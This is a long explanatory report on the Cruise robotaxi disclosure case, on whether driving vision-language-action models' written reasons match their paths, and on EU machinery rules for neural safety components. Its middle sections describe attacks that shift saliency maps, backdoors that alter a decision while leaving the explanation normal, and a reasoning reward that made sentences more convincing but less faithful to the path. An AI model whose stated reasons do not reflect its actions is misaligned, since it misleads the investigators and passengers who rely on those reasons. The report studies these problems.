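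In the meeting, the video cut out before the car moved again. At least two Cruise employees recalled that the presenter also paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. He or an official then said that nobody would want the car to move while a person was trapped under it. The remark was probably about the rescue, but an official who had not seen the dragging could have concluded that the car had stayed where it was.

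Cruise also omitted the dragging from its first two written reports to NHTSA. In its instructions, NHTSA asks for a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the report due within a day, and the lawyers who reviewed the draft did not add it. Before the ten-day report, he asked colleagues for any updates, particularly on the pedestrian. One replied that there were none, referring to her medical condition, and the paralegal reported to NHTSA that nothing had changed. Cruise first described the dragging in its 30-day report, after GM had pressed Cruise to include it.

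The DMV and Cruise disagree about whether Cruise showed the full video at their meeting. All but one of the Cruise attendees said it did. The DMV maintains that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played the full video or tried to, but considers the dispute irrelevant because nobody told the DMV about the dragging. Two employees had heard that a colleague who attended was relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging.

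Accounts of the CPUC call also conflict. A Cruise employee says he offered to play the video, but the CPUC analyst declared under oath that the employee did not. Two weeks later, Cruise enclosed the video with its answers to the CPUC's written questions. Those answers described the car pulling out of its lane but still left out the dragging.

The connection worked in the last meeting of the day, with the city departments. The officials saw the car move again, asked to see the video several more times, and asked whether the woman was underneath, and Cruise's staff said yes. With a working connection, officials in the earlier meetings might have asked the same questions.

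### Mistake or deception

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. The firm thought it implausible that Cruise would hide the dragging from the DMV while sending the full video to NHTSA on the same day. This is a reasonable argument that there was no plan to suppress the video, but a weaker defence of staff who had prepared an answer about the dragging and did not give it when the video failed.

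The law firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. Luu argues that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. If so, people who come from those companies to work on cars may not realise how much more openness a safety regulator expects.

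Ten months after the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to Claims Journal (2024). *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, gives the charge as providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. This is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding. But the law firm was working for Cruise, and Cruise made the admission as part of a deal with prosecutors, so no court has weighed the evidence on intent at a trial.

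### Penalties and the end of the robotaxi business

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It cited the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement, which the DMV had learned about from another government agency. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere, replaced much of its senior leadership and cut its workforce by 24%.

The fines came in 2024:

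- The CPUC imposed $112,500, the maximum under state law, after Cruise had offered $75,000, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*. The California Public Utilities Commission had arrived at the figure by counting $7,500 for each of the 15 days it went without a full account.
- NHTSA obtained a civil penalty of $1.5 million in a consent order, which also required a corrective action plan. Cruise maintained that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith, as the Products Liability Law Reporter notes.
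- The criminal case ended in a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back the charge as long as the company keeps to the terms.

These add up to about $2.1 million. SFist (2024), a local news site, reports that Cruise also paid the pedestrian $8 million in a settlement and that state regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation.

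Losing the permits probably did more damage than the fines. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. It did not name the collision as a reason, though the permit suspension had already halted Cruise's driverless service in California.

### When the operator writes the account

The car's data were sound and nobody manipulated an algorithmic explanation, but the account that people gave of the data was incomplete. A better explanation method would not have solved the problem, because a faithful explanation of the second movement would have been that the car was pulling over after a side impact. That describes how the software chose the manoeuvre, but not what had happened to the pedestrian.

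The case is better evidence about duties that depend on the operator's own narrative. Such a duty works only if the person writing the report knows the facts and the company wants to disclose them. More than 100 people at Cruise had heard about the dragging before the report was drafted, but the paralegal who drafted it had not. According to an NHTSA statement quoted by SFist, the agency discovered the omission from a video it had requested. It could do so only because it had evidence other than Cruise's description. The new UN rules would require images until seven seconds after the impact, which would have captured most of the dragging but not the car coming to rest.

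People can also watch a recording and miss what it shows. If Cruise's staff are right, DMV officials saw the full video but missed the dragging, some because they had looked away in shock. A regulator therefore also needs the company's written account, which commits the company to a version of events that others can check against the recording.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the parties disputed whether the manufacturer had withheld the recording itself. In April 2019, a man in Key Largo, Florida, drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection at about 100 km/h while reaching for a dropped phone. The car was equipped with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

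The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. Tesla said it had mistakenly but honestly believed it did not have the material. Cruise's regulators could ask for a video that everyone agreed existed, but a court order to hand over data achieves little if the company believes, or claims, that it has none.

On 1 August 2025, a jury found Tesla partly responsible. The law firm WSHB calls this the first US verdict to hold the company liable for a wrongful death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. The verdict does not settle whether Tesla withheld the data deliberately. In February 2026, a federal judge upheld the $243 million award, finding that the evidence more than supported it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the case as pending. In another brief supporting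 Tesla, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects to the $200 million in punitive damages, arguing that the jury held the driver primarily responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible.

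## Driving models that show or state their reasons

After the Cruise collision, people at the company wrote the account of what the car had done, but some newer driving models produce an account while they drive. If one of them brakes for the poster at the bus shelter, the display might show a saliency map, which is the camera image with the poster highlighted, or a sentence such as "Slowing for a pedestrian at the kerb". A separate program computes the saliency map from the model, while the model writes the sentence itself.

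Engineers want such accounts mainly for end-to-end systems, which have no separate components to inspect. But training these systems as a whole avoids a build-up of errors, as Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) explain in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. In a car with separate components, one component's mistake passes to all the later ones and can grow on the way.

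### Why a map can change when the decision does not

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, or slope, of the model's score at each pixel. Take a single pixel whose brightness $x$ runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two models that score how likely it is that a pedestrian is ahead:

$$A(x) = 0.4 + 0.2x \qquad\qquad B(x) = 0.4 + 0.2x + 0.00025\,\sin(800x)$$

The two scores never differ by more than 0.00025, so a car would brake in practically the same situations with either model. But their slopes differ a great deal:

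$$A'(x) = 0.2 \qquad\qquad B'(x) = 0.2 + 0.2\cos(800x)$$

Model A has a slope of 0.2 everywhere. Model B has a slope of 0.4 at $x = 0$ and almost exactly 0 at $x = 1/255$, which is the next brightness level in an ordinary digital image. A map of model B would show the pixel as bright at $x = 0$ and dark at $x = 1/255$, although the score only rises from 0.4000 to 0.4008.

Both maps correctly give the slope at one point, but people use them to answer questions about larger changes, such as whether the car would still have braked without the poster. Over larger changes, two models whose scores agree must also roughly agree in average slope. If their scores never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, their average slopes over a distance $h$ can differ by at most $2\varepsilon/h$, which in the example is 0.005 when the brightness changes by 0.1. This limit grows without bound as $h$ shrinks towards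 zero, so the gradients can differ by any amount even when the scores are close. SmoothGrad makes use of the agreement over larger distances by averaging gradients over nearby images. Averaged over a whole wave, model B's slope is also 0.2.

A manufacturer could run into the problem even without an attacker. Suppose model A is last month's software and model B is the update. The car drives as before, but an engineer who compares the two models' maps might conclude that the update changed what the car responds to.

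Ghorbani and colleagues exploited the weakness deliberately in a 2019 conference paper, moving the bright area from a truck to a cloud. Baniecki and Biecek credit the paper as the first attack on explanation methods. The search for the altered image also uses gradients, but it follows the slope of the explanation instead of the score, and it rejects any change that is too large or that alters the label.

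One defence is to average the maps from several methods, because an attacker usually targets only one. Baniecki and Biecek describe an experiment in which an attack changed a Guided Backpropagation map, while the average of three other methods changed much less. Averaging makes the map more stable but not necessarily more accurate. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation maps hardly depend on the model, so an average that included one would be stable partly because it depended less on the model.

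The survey also covers backdoors, which someone plants during training so that a particular pattern in the image triggers different behaviour. In one variant, the pattern changes the decision but not the explanation. If a sticker on a road sign triggered such a backdoor and the car crashed, an investigator who then computed a saliency map would see a normal one. Researchers still use these maps for driving. Atakishiyev and colleagues list eight studies that apply them to end-to-end systems, and none that translates a whole driving network into a model people can read.

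### How engineers taught driving models to write

In 2018, the BDD-X data set provided a small number of human-written explanations of driving videos. Later data sets had more text and richer wording, produced with language models, according to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA. One of them, LingoQA, from the British self-driving company Wayve, consists of questions and answers about driving scenes. Others broke each explanation into steps, from what the car detects to what it should do.

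NVIDIA's researchers found much of this text unsuitable for teaching a car to drive. Some was vague, such as advice to be cautious that didn't specify a driving decision. Some gave reasons that had little to do with the manoeuvre, such as sunny weather. The people or programs writing the labels often had the whole clip, so they sometimes explained a decision by something that happened after it.

Their own data set, Chain of Causation, covers 700,000 video segments. An annotator first lists what could have mattered in the two seconds before a decision. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks what the car did from a fixed list of 15 decisions, such as yielding or changing lanes, and writes a sentence linking the two. For example, the car may nudge left because a stopped truck blocks the right side of the lane. People write or check roughly a tenth of the labels, and language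 models such as GPT-5 produce the rest.

These sentences are all post-hoc explanations. The annotators infer the reason from video without asking the driver. A model trained on their sentences learns what a sensible observer would say about a manoeuvre, which may not be why the model makes it.

Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model, a type that takes in camera images, writes text and outputs a path. A language model processes the images and the car's recent movement and writes a sentence, typically about 40 word fragments long. A second network, the action expert, then refines random numbers step by step into accelerations and steering curves for the next six seconds. The whole cycle takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the sentence.

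*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert can use everything the language model has stored internally about the images, the car's movement and the sentence. The sentence can therefore influence the path, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will. If the images alone are enough to predict the path, training can produce an action expert that makes little use of the sentence.

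NVIDIA tried to strengthen the link with rewards in a last stage of training. One reward came from another AI model, which compared the sentence with a reference sentence and graded it from 0 to 5. Another was a consistency score. A program converted the planned path into simple actions such as slowing or steering left, and awarded 1 if they matched the sentence and 0 if they did not. The researchers tested the rewards on a small version of the model:

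| Training | Grade of the reasoning | Consistency score | Close encounters with other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With a reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With rewards for reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With a further reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

In the second row, training that improved the sentences by almost half also made them match the path less often, which is a concern for anyone who judges explanations by how good they sound. The consistency reward fixed this, but about one sentence in seven still failed the check. The check also covers only what the car does, so a model that wrote "slowing for a pedestrian" but slowed because of a shadow would pass.

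### Whether the words match the path

Other researchers have since tested the models NVIDIA released. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took scenes in which a model had written that it would go left or right, and checked whether its planned path ended on that side. The path matched the stated direction in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about the same as chance. For AutoVLA, a model from another group, it matched in 187 of 202 scenes on one data set and 66 of 74 on another.

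The test is probably too strict for the NVIDIA models. Their list of decisions includes brief nudges around an obstacle, after which the car returns to its line. On a left-hand bend, a car that nudges right around a parked van still ends up to the left of where it started. The test would count this as a contradiction, which would explain some of the failures. But an investigator who had only the words "nudge right" still could not have known which side the car would be on six seconds later.

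The released Alpamayo-R1 had also been trained only by imitation, so NVIDIA's figure of 0.85 does not apply to it. Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, but it matched no more often.

### Whether the path depends on the words

A model's words can match its planned driving even if they have no effect on it. Given a navigation instruction to turn left, for example, the model may write "turning left" and plan a left turn, each directly from the instruction. To test whether the words affect the plan, researchers have to change only the words and see whether the plan changes.

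Manalu and colleagues did this with four models. They let each model write its reasoning, replaced the text with an altered version, and had the model plan a path from the altered text and the original images. In one edit, "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" became an instruction to nudge right because of a truck on the left. Since any change of wording might disturb a model a little, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

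$$\Delta_T = d_T - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Here $d_T$ is the average distance between the original path and the path after edit $T$. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. These are the results in metres for three of the models on NVIDIA's driving data, with the paraphrase effect subtracted in every row but the last:

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reasoning | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
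| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Rewrite the decision as a different one | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision with a fixed phrase | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA, whose words match its path so well, responded more to the presence of text than to its content. The words and the path probably have common causes, so the words can predict the path well without being a reason for it. Alpamayo-1.5's path, by contrast, depends on the content of its sentence more than any other model's does, though even the strongest edit had less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting the sentence changed almost nothing, so the model can apparently plan without it, but a false sentence can still push it off course.

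A weak link between the written reason and the path may be good for safety. If a model wrongly writes that the road is clear when the cameras show a child on it, the path should follow the cameras. But a sentence that has little effect on the path is a poor explanation of it. Manalu and colleagues caution that a larger shift does not mean better or worse driving.

They also edited the images by removing an object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and filling in the background realistically. When they ran the model again, the new text consistently stopped mentioning the object, but the new path did not always match the new decision. The text therefore seems fairly reliable about which objects the language model has detected, but much less reliable about why the car moves as it does.

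Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained their own models with parts of the input missing. They used 50,000 driving scenes, for which GPT-4.1 had written explanations of what an expert driver did. In simulations where other traffic did not react to the car, the full model scored 92.4 out of 100 over three seconds. A version that wrote no reasoning scored 92.6, and one with neither reasoning nor camera images scored 92.5. When they instead removed the data on speed, past movement and route, the score fell to 79.2.

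They then replaced the full model's decision with one from an unrelated scene, and the model still scored 92.2. In another test they mirrored the record of the car's recent sideways movement, so that a drift to the left looked like a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, the model wrote correct reasoning from the images but planned a path in the opposite direction.

A model that drives equally well without cameras is mostly extending the car's present movement, which works for three seconds on most roads. A test that a model can pass without cameras may also be unable to show that reasoning helps. NVIDIA found larger benefits on difficult scenes, where the average error in the predicted path fell from 0.99 to 0.87 metres when the model also learned to write reasons. In simulation, the share of runs in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. But these gains do not show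 that the car follows the written reasons. Learning to name the relevant truck might improve how a model processes images, and the car would then drive better even if the action expert did not use the written reasons.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that drive well also understand what causes what on the road. In its example, a car approaches a green light with a pedestrian standing near the crossing and a parked car on the right. The car proceeds because of the light, the pedestrian would matter only after stepping out, and the parked car is irrelevant. Thirteen models answered 7,285 questions of this kind. The best model got 70.6% right, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and four models did worse than guessing. The models' scores on these questions had almost no correlation with their accuracy in predicting paths (−0.1).

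Training for driving seems to damage this kind of understanding. Chembu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5 got 36.9% of the questions right, compared with 70.6% for the general model they matched it with. Part of the drop may reflect format, because they counted any answer their program could not read as wrong. They also swapped Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning in one scene, and its path did not change. Manalu and colleagues did find an effect across hundreds of scenes, which is much stronger evidence, so the reasoning probably has a small but real influence on this model.

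The evidence on general language models is similarly mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that their written reasons help to predict their behaviour on average, but those reasons can still leave out an influence that shifted the decision. Driving models like Alpamayo have an extra weakness, because a separate network turns the result of the reasoning into movement, whereas a language model answering a question produces both its reasons and its answer as text.

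### What passengers make of right and wrong explanations

In a small survey reported in *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 people expected to trust a self-driving car more if it explained its actions, and 21 felt uneasy when they could not understand what it was doing.

Wrong explanations have the opposite effect, even if the car drives well. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people videos of simulated drives and analysed the results for 24 scenes. Each scene came in three versions with identical driving. In the first, the car braked and correctly announced that a pedestrian was crossing. In the second, it wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason for braking. In the third and worst, it announced that it was merging right because of a cyclist, while it was braking for the pedestrian. The figures in the table are average ratings from 0 to 10, except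 in the last row.

| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People rated the driving lower because of the commentary. Their confidence fell further when the announced action would have caused an accident had the car taken it. Kaufman and colleagues found this surprising, but it is reasonable if the commentary reveals what the car detects, since a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make a worse mistake next time. If the car's path hardly depends on the commentary, a wrong statement is much weaker evidence about the driving, and a correct one also deserves less trust. Passengers can't tell from the statement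 itself whether the path depends on it.

The participants were mostly young, with an average age of 24. They watched videos of 10 to 30 seconds and said what they would prefer to do, but never had to do it. Real takeovers last only a few seconds, so a driver may have to act before the announcement finishes. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study in which people drove more safely when the car announced both what it was doing and why, although they preferred to hear only the reason.

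In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) put 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator and varied how much detail the explanations gave. A specific explanation might be "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane". Vague explanations left out such details, so passengers could not tell from them when the software had mistaken a van for a bus. Passengers felt less safe and more anxious when specific explanations revealed many mistakes instead of a few. Their wish to take control, which they had no means of acting on, differed significantly between the vague explanations and the specific ones with many mistakes, but not between the two specific versions.

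These results give manufacturers a reason to keep the commentary vague. If a car announces only a "vehicle ahead", passengers will rarely notice a mistake and may stay calmer. An engineer or a remote operator needs the detail this omits, so the same car might reasonably log a detailed explanation and announce a vaguer one. But if the manufacturer keeps announcements vague to make passengers comfortable, their trust will no longer depend on how well the software recognises what is on the road.

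### For the engineer and for the investigator

For debugging, a model's stated reasons only need to be right often enough to save time. An engineer could search a month of logs for every stop that the model attributed to a pedestrian and compare them with the camera images. If many of the stops happened beside bus shelters with posters, she would have found in an afternoon that the model probably mistakes pictures of people for pedestrians. When a stated reason misleads her, she loses an hour. The object-removal tests support this use, since the models' text changed to match what was in the images. NVIDIA proposes checking the reasoning while the car drives, and an engineer could also examine the moments when a stated reason contradicts the car's path.

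An investigator usually has only one crash to study, and much more is at stake. Suppose the van driver sues, and the log contains "Slowing for a pedestrian at the kerb", written a tenth of a second before the car braked. This sentence has one advantage over anything Cruise's staff wrote, which is that the model produced it before the collision, when nobody had a reason to slant the account. It is fair evidence that the language model mistook the poster for a person, and the images required by the UN regulation would show that nobody was there.

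The model's sentence is much weaker evidence that the car braked for the reason it gives. The action expert might have produced the same path without the sentence, as Alpamayo-1.5 usually did. The manufacturer also chose the rewards that shaped the wording. The wording could mislead even if the manufacturer didn't intend it to, because a reward for good reasoning was enough to make sentences more convincing and less consistent with the path. A court may find a fluent, sensible reason more persuasive than a table of sensor readings, although the readings should carry more weight.

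After replaying the scene without the poster, the investigator can test whether the sentence affected the braking by putting the poster back, changing the sentence and running the replay again. If the car doesn't brake without the poster but brakes as before with the changed sentence, the poster caused the stop, not the sentence. If changing the sentence alone prevents the braking, the written reason was part of the cause. She should repeat each replay several times, because the action expert starts from random numbers and its path can vary slightly between runs. If she can't get the software, she should treat the sentence as a lead and rely on the recorded images and movements to establish what happened.

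## Industrial machines under the EU Machinery Regulation

Neural networks can also stop factory robots when they detect a person. Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot cell, a work area in which a robot arm stacks heavy parts and a network monitors a camera feed to halt the arm when somebody approaches. The manufacturer trained the network before selling the cell, and it does not keep learning in the factory.

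From 20 January 2027, new machines sold in the EU must comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. The manufacturer must assess the machine's risks, meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III, and sign a declaration that it has done so. Most of the requirements concern features such as guards, brakes and emergency stops, but a few apply only to machinery that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can work with varying levels of autonomy. The Regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour, so it is unclear whether these few requirements apply to the robot cell.

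### What the machine has to tell its operators

One of the special rules is in section 1.1.6 of Annex III, on ergonomics. Manufacturers must keep operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress to a minimum, taking several principles into account. These include, where relevant, designing self-evolving machinery to respond appropriately to people and to communicate its planned actions ("such as what it is going to do ...") to operators in a way they can understand.

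This goes further than the UN rules for automated vehicles, which don't require a car to report why it is braking. The message also has to suit every operator, which under the Regulation includes people who install, clean or repair the robot as well as those who run it, but not people who only walk past.

The duty concerns planned actions, so it may not cover the reason for a sudden stop. In the robot cell, the duty matters most before a restart. The Regulation lets a machine in automatic mode restart by itself after a stop if this creates no danger, and the display might show "Restarting because the area is clear". If a worker is crouching behind a pallet, out of the camera's view, a colleague who trusts this message may not shout a warning. "Restarting because the camera detects nobody" would be safer, since it is true even when the camera misses someone.

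Section 1.1.6 requires the message to be comprehensible but sets no standard of accuracy. The message can easily be accurate about the part of the system that programmers wrote. If the rule is to stop whenever the network's score for "person" passes a threshold, then "stopping because a person was detected" accurately describes the rule. But it doesn't explain why the network mistook a coat on a hook for a person. Under Annex III, a manufacturer that can't fully meet an objective given the state of the art must come as close as possible, so it could argue that nobody can yet give reliable reasons for what a network detects.

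### What the machine has to record

Section 1.2.1, on control systems, requires two kinds of record. The table compares them with the duty to inform operators.

| Information | Which machines | How long it must be kept | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned actions, such as what the machine will do and why | Self-evolving machinery, where relevant | No period set | Operators |
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | Self-evolving machinery | One year after collection | A national authority that gives reasons for its request |
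| A log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale | All machinery | Five years after the upload | A national authority that gives reasons for its request |

Both records are kept only to show whether the machine complies with Annex III, so an injured worker can't use section 1.2.1 to demand the data. If she sues 18 months after the accident, the decision data may no longer exist.

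The Regulation doesn't specify which data about a decision the machine must record. A camera that takes ten images a second produces about 315 million decisions a year. The network's scores for these decisions take little storage, but the images would fill about 32 terabytes even at 100 kilobytes each. The manufacturer might therefore keep images only when the robot stops. Those images would help a technician investigate needless stops. But if the network makes the more dangerous error of missing a worker, and the arm hits her, there will be no image from the moment it missed her.

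An investigator who had the image could run it through the same software again and test altered versions, as with the poster at the bus shelter. The Regulation makes this easier because it requires the machine to be able to identify its installed safety software at any time. If the investigator had only a score of 0.03 for "person", she would know that the network had missed the worker, but not whether the cause was dust, a dark jacket or the worker's posture.

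Other rules in section 1.2.1 limit the machine's behavior regardless of what causes it. Self-evolving machinery must never act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. In all machinery, neither the machine nor its operators may change the control system's settings or rules in ways that could be dangerous, including while the machine is learning. An engineer can enforce the movement limits with an ordinary controller, without understanding the network.

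### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

Many manufacturers can assess their own machines. Other machines must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. Part A of the Regulation's Annex I lists the products that always need this outside assessment, including safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

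Part B includes devices that detect the presence of people. Their manufacturers can avoid a notified body only by applying harmonised standards, which are European standards adopted at the Commission's request, that cover all the relevant requirements. Robot cells as such are on neither list. The treatment of the vision system therefore depends on how the manufacturer sells it and on whether a network frozen after training counts as self-evolving:

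| How the vision system is sold | If frozen networks count | If they don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, as a safety component | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover all the requirements and the manufacturer applies them |
| Built into the robot cell | Notified body, for the vision system only | The manufacturer's own assessment |

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that frozen networks do count because the risk comes from how a system acquired its behaviour, and a frozen network still responds to new situations using rules that nobody wrote. Intertek sells assessments of this kind, so it would benefit from the broad reading, but the Regulation partly supports that reading. The criteria for Part A include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and both apply to frozen networks.

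Other wording favours the narrow reading. Manufacturers must consider hazards that could arise during a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen network doesn't evolve after sale. Germany's association of accident insurers, DGUV, also distinguishes in its testing principles between systems that stop learning, which should then behave the same way throughout their use, and systems that keep learning, which must not dangerously influence safety functions. But if manufacturers followed that restriction strictly, few safety functions would learn in use, and on the narrow reading the two entries in Part A would cover very little.

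The special rules in Annex III depend on the same term. On the narrow reading, the manufacturer of the robot cell wouldn't have to record the network's decisions for a year or tell operators why the robot is about to move. A frozen network is easier to control than one that keeps learning, but it is no easier to explain, so the case for recording its decisions is almost as strong.

The Commission's guide to the Regulation might clarify the term, but it won't be binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page that tracks the drafting, the editors had not agreed on the part about AI safety functions by October 2026. The Commission's expert group endorsed four other chapters on 5 November. IBF Solutions also reports that four European associations, including those for construction equipment and machine tools, have asked to postpone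 both entries in Part A.

The dispute may make little difference at first for vision systems sold separately. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record concerns that existing standards only partly cover the new requirements, especially on AI and cybersecurity. Unless the standards cover them fully, the manufacturer needs a notified body on either reading. The dispute matters more for systems built into a machine, because on the narrow reading the manufacturer could assess the robot cell without a notified body.

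Even on the broad reading, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) limit the notified body's examination to the embedded learning system rather than the whole cell. But whether the arm stops in time also depends on its speed, brakes and load. A notified body could correctly approve a network that detects people within 0.3 seconds, while the manufacturer alone decides whether that is fast enough.

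### Moving machinery out of most of the AI Act

The robot cell would originally have come under the AI Act as well. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give almost the same example of a safety component, a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. Under the draft, such a component is high-risk if it falls in Part A or Part B of the machinery rules, even if the manufacturer is allowed to do the assessment itself.

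In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, so that most of the Act no longer covers it directly. The duties that manufacturers will now not face under the Act include three that concern transparency:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically.
- Article 13 requires instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limits and help users interpret its output. Where applicable, they must also describe any features that help explain that output.
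- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes understanding what it can and cannot do.

The Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect these duties, along with the AI Act's rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own duties for AI in products will start, so moving the duties need not cause further delay. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

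Some duties may disappear, however. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. It no longer applies to machinery, and the Commission does not have to reflect it in the new requirements. The Machinery Regulation mainly governs the design and sale of machines, so workers would have to rely on employment law for this information. The new requirements will also cover only high-risk systems. If frozen networks don't count as self-evolving, a network built into a robot cell would probably not be high-risk, and its manufacturer would not have to meet them.

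Industry argues that the change will save money. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by a trade association for technology companies, welcomed the end of double assessments and claimed this would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year, which is an advocate's upper estimate. Germany's association of machine builders, VDMA, also favoured the change but complained during the negotiations that lawmakers were attaching complicated new provisions to it. VDMA preferred keeping the original rules to a "halfway solution" that might create more confusion.

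Critics doubt that the replacement will protect workers equally well. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* points out that AI is increasingly replacing mechanical safeguards or human judgement, and that workers can die if it fails. It calls for failures to remain traceable and human oversight to remain effective. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, describes the aim as reorganising the duties without removing them, but adds that the result depends on what the Commission writes. The law requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and critics can hold the Commission to that, but it doesn't settle how much detail about a network's decisions a machine builder will have to disclose.

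### How safety engineers justify a learned component

Long before these laws, engineers used methods known as functional safety to show that a control system was safe enough. The basic standard, IEC 61508, sets four safety integrity levels. At level 2, a function that operates continuously or often must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers calculate such rates for hardware from data on how often switches, sensors and chips break. Software doesn't wear out, so they control its faults with written requirements, reviews and tests.

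A neural network fits neither approach well, because it has no broken parts to count and reviewers can't check its millions of weights line by line against a requirement. An article in DGUV Forum (2025), the accident insurers' magazine, concludes that classical methods can't rigorously prove that AI used to protect people from machines is safe. These systems are fundamentally deterministic, but they often seem not to be, because tiny changes in conditions can affect their output. The fragility that affects explanations can therefore also affect a machine's safety stop.

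Testing alone would take a very long time. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than $\lambda$, the manufacturer needs enough failure-free hours to satisfy

$$e^{-\lambda t} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda t \approx 3.$$

To demonstrate a rate of one dangerous failure in a million hours, a manufacturer would need about three million hours of operation without one. That would take one robot 342 years, or a thousand robots about four months. The factories where the robots ran would also have to resemble those of future customers, and the manufacturer couldn't simply apply the result to a retrained network.

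Engineers therefore avoid relying on the network alone. If people approach the robot ten times an hour and the network misses one approach in 10,000, it would miss someone once every thousand hours, which is a thousand times too often for level 2. The manufacturer could add a laser scanner, a conventional device that stops the arm when anything enters a marked zone. If the scanner also misses one approach in 10,000, and the two fail independently, both would miss the same person only once in ten million hours.

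The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the network and the scanner fail independently. If even 1% of the network's misses happen in dust so thick that it also blinds the scanner, both will fail together about once in 100,000 hours, ten times more often than level 2 allows. The engineers could add a monitor that measures how clearly a fixed mark on the wall appears in the camera image and stops the robot when the mark fades. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires protective devices to remain fully effective or give a stop command. A stationary arm is usually safe, so stopping is an easier fallback for the robot than for a car, which may be hit from behind.

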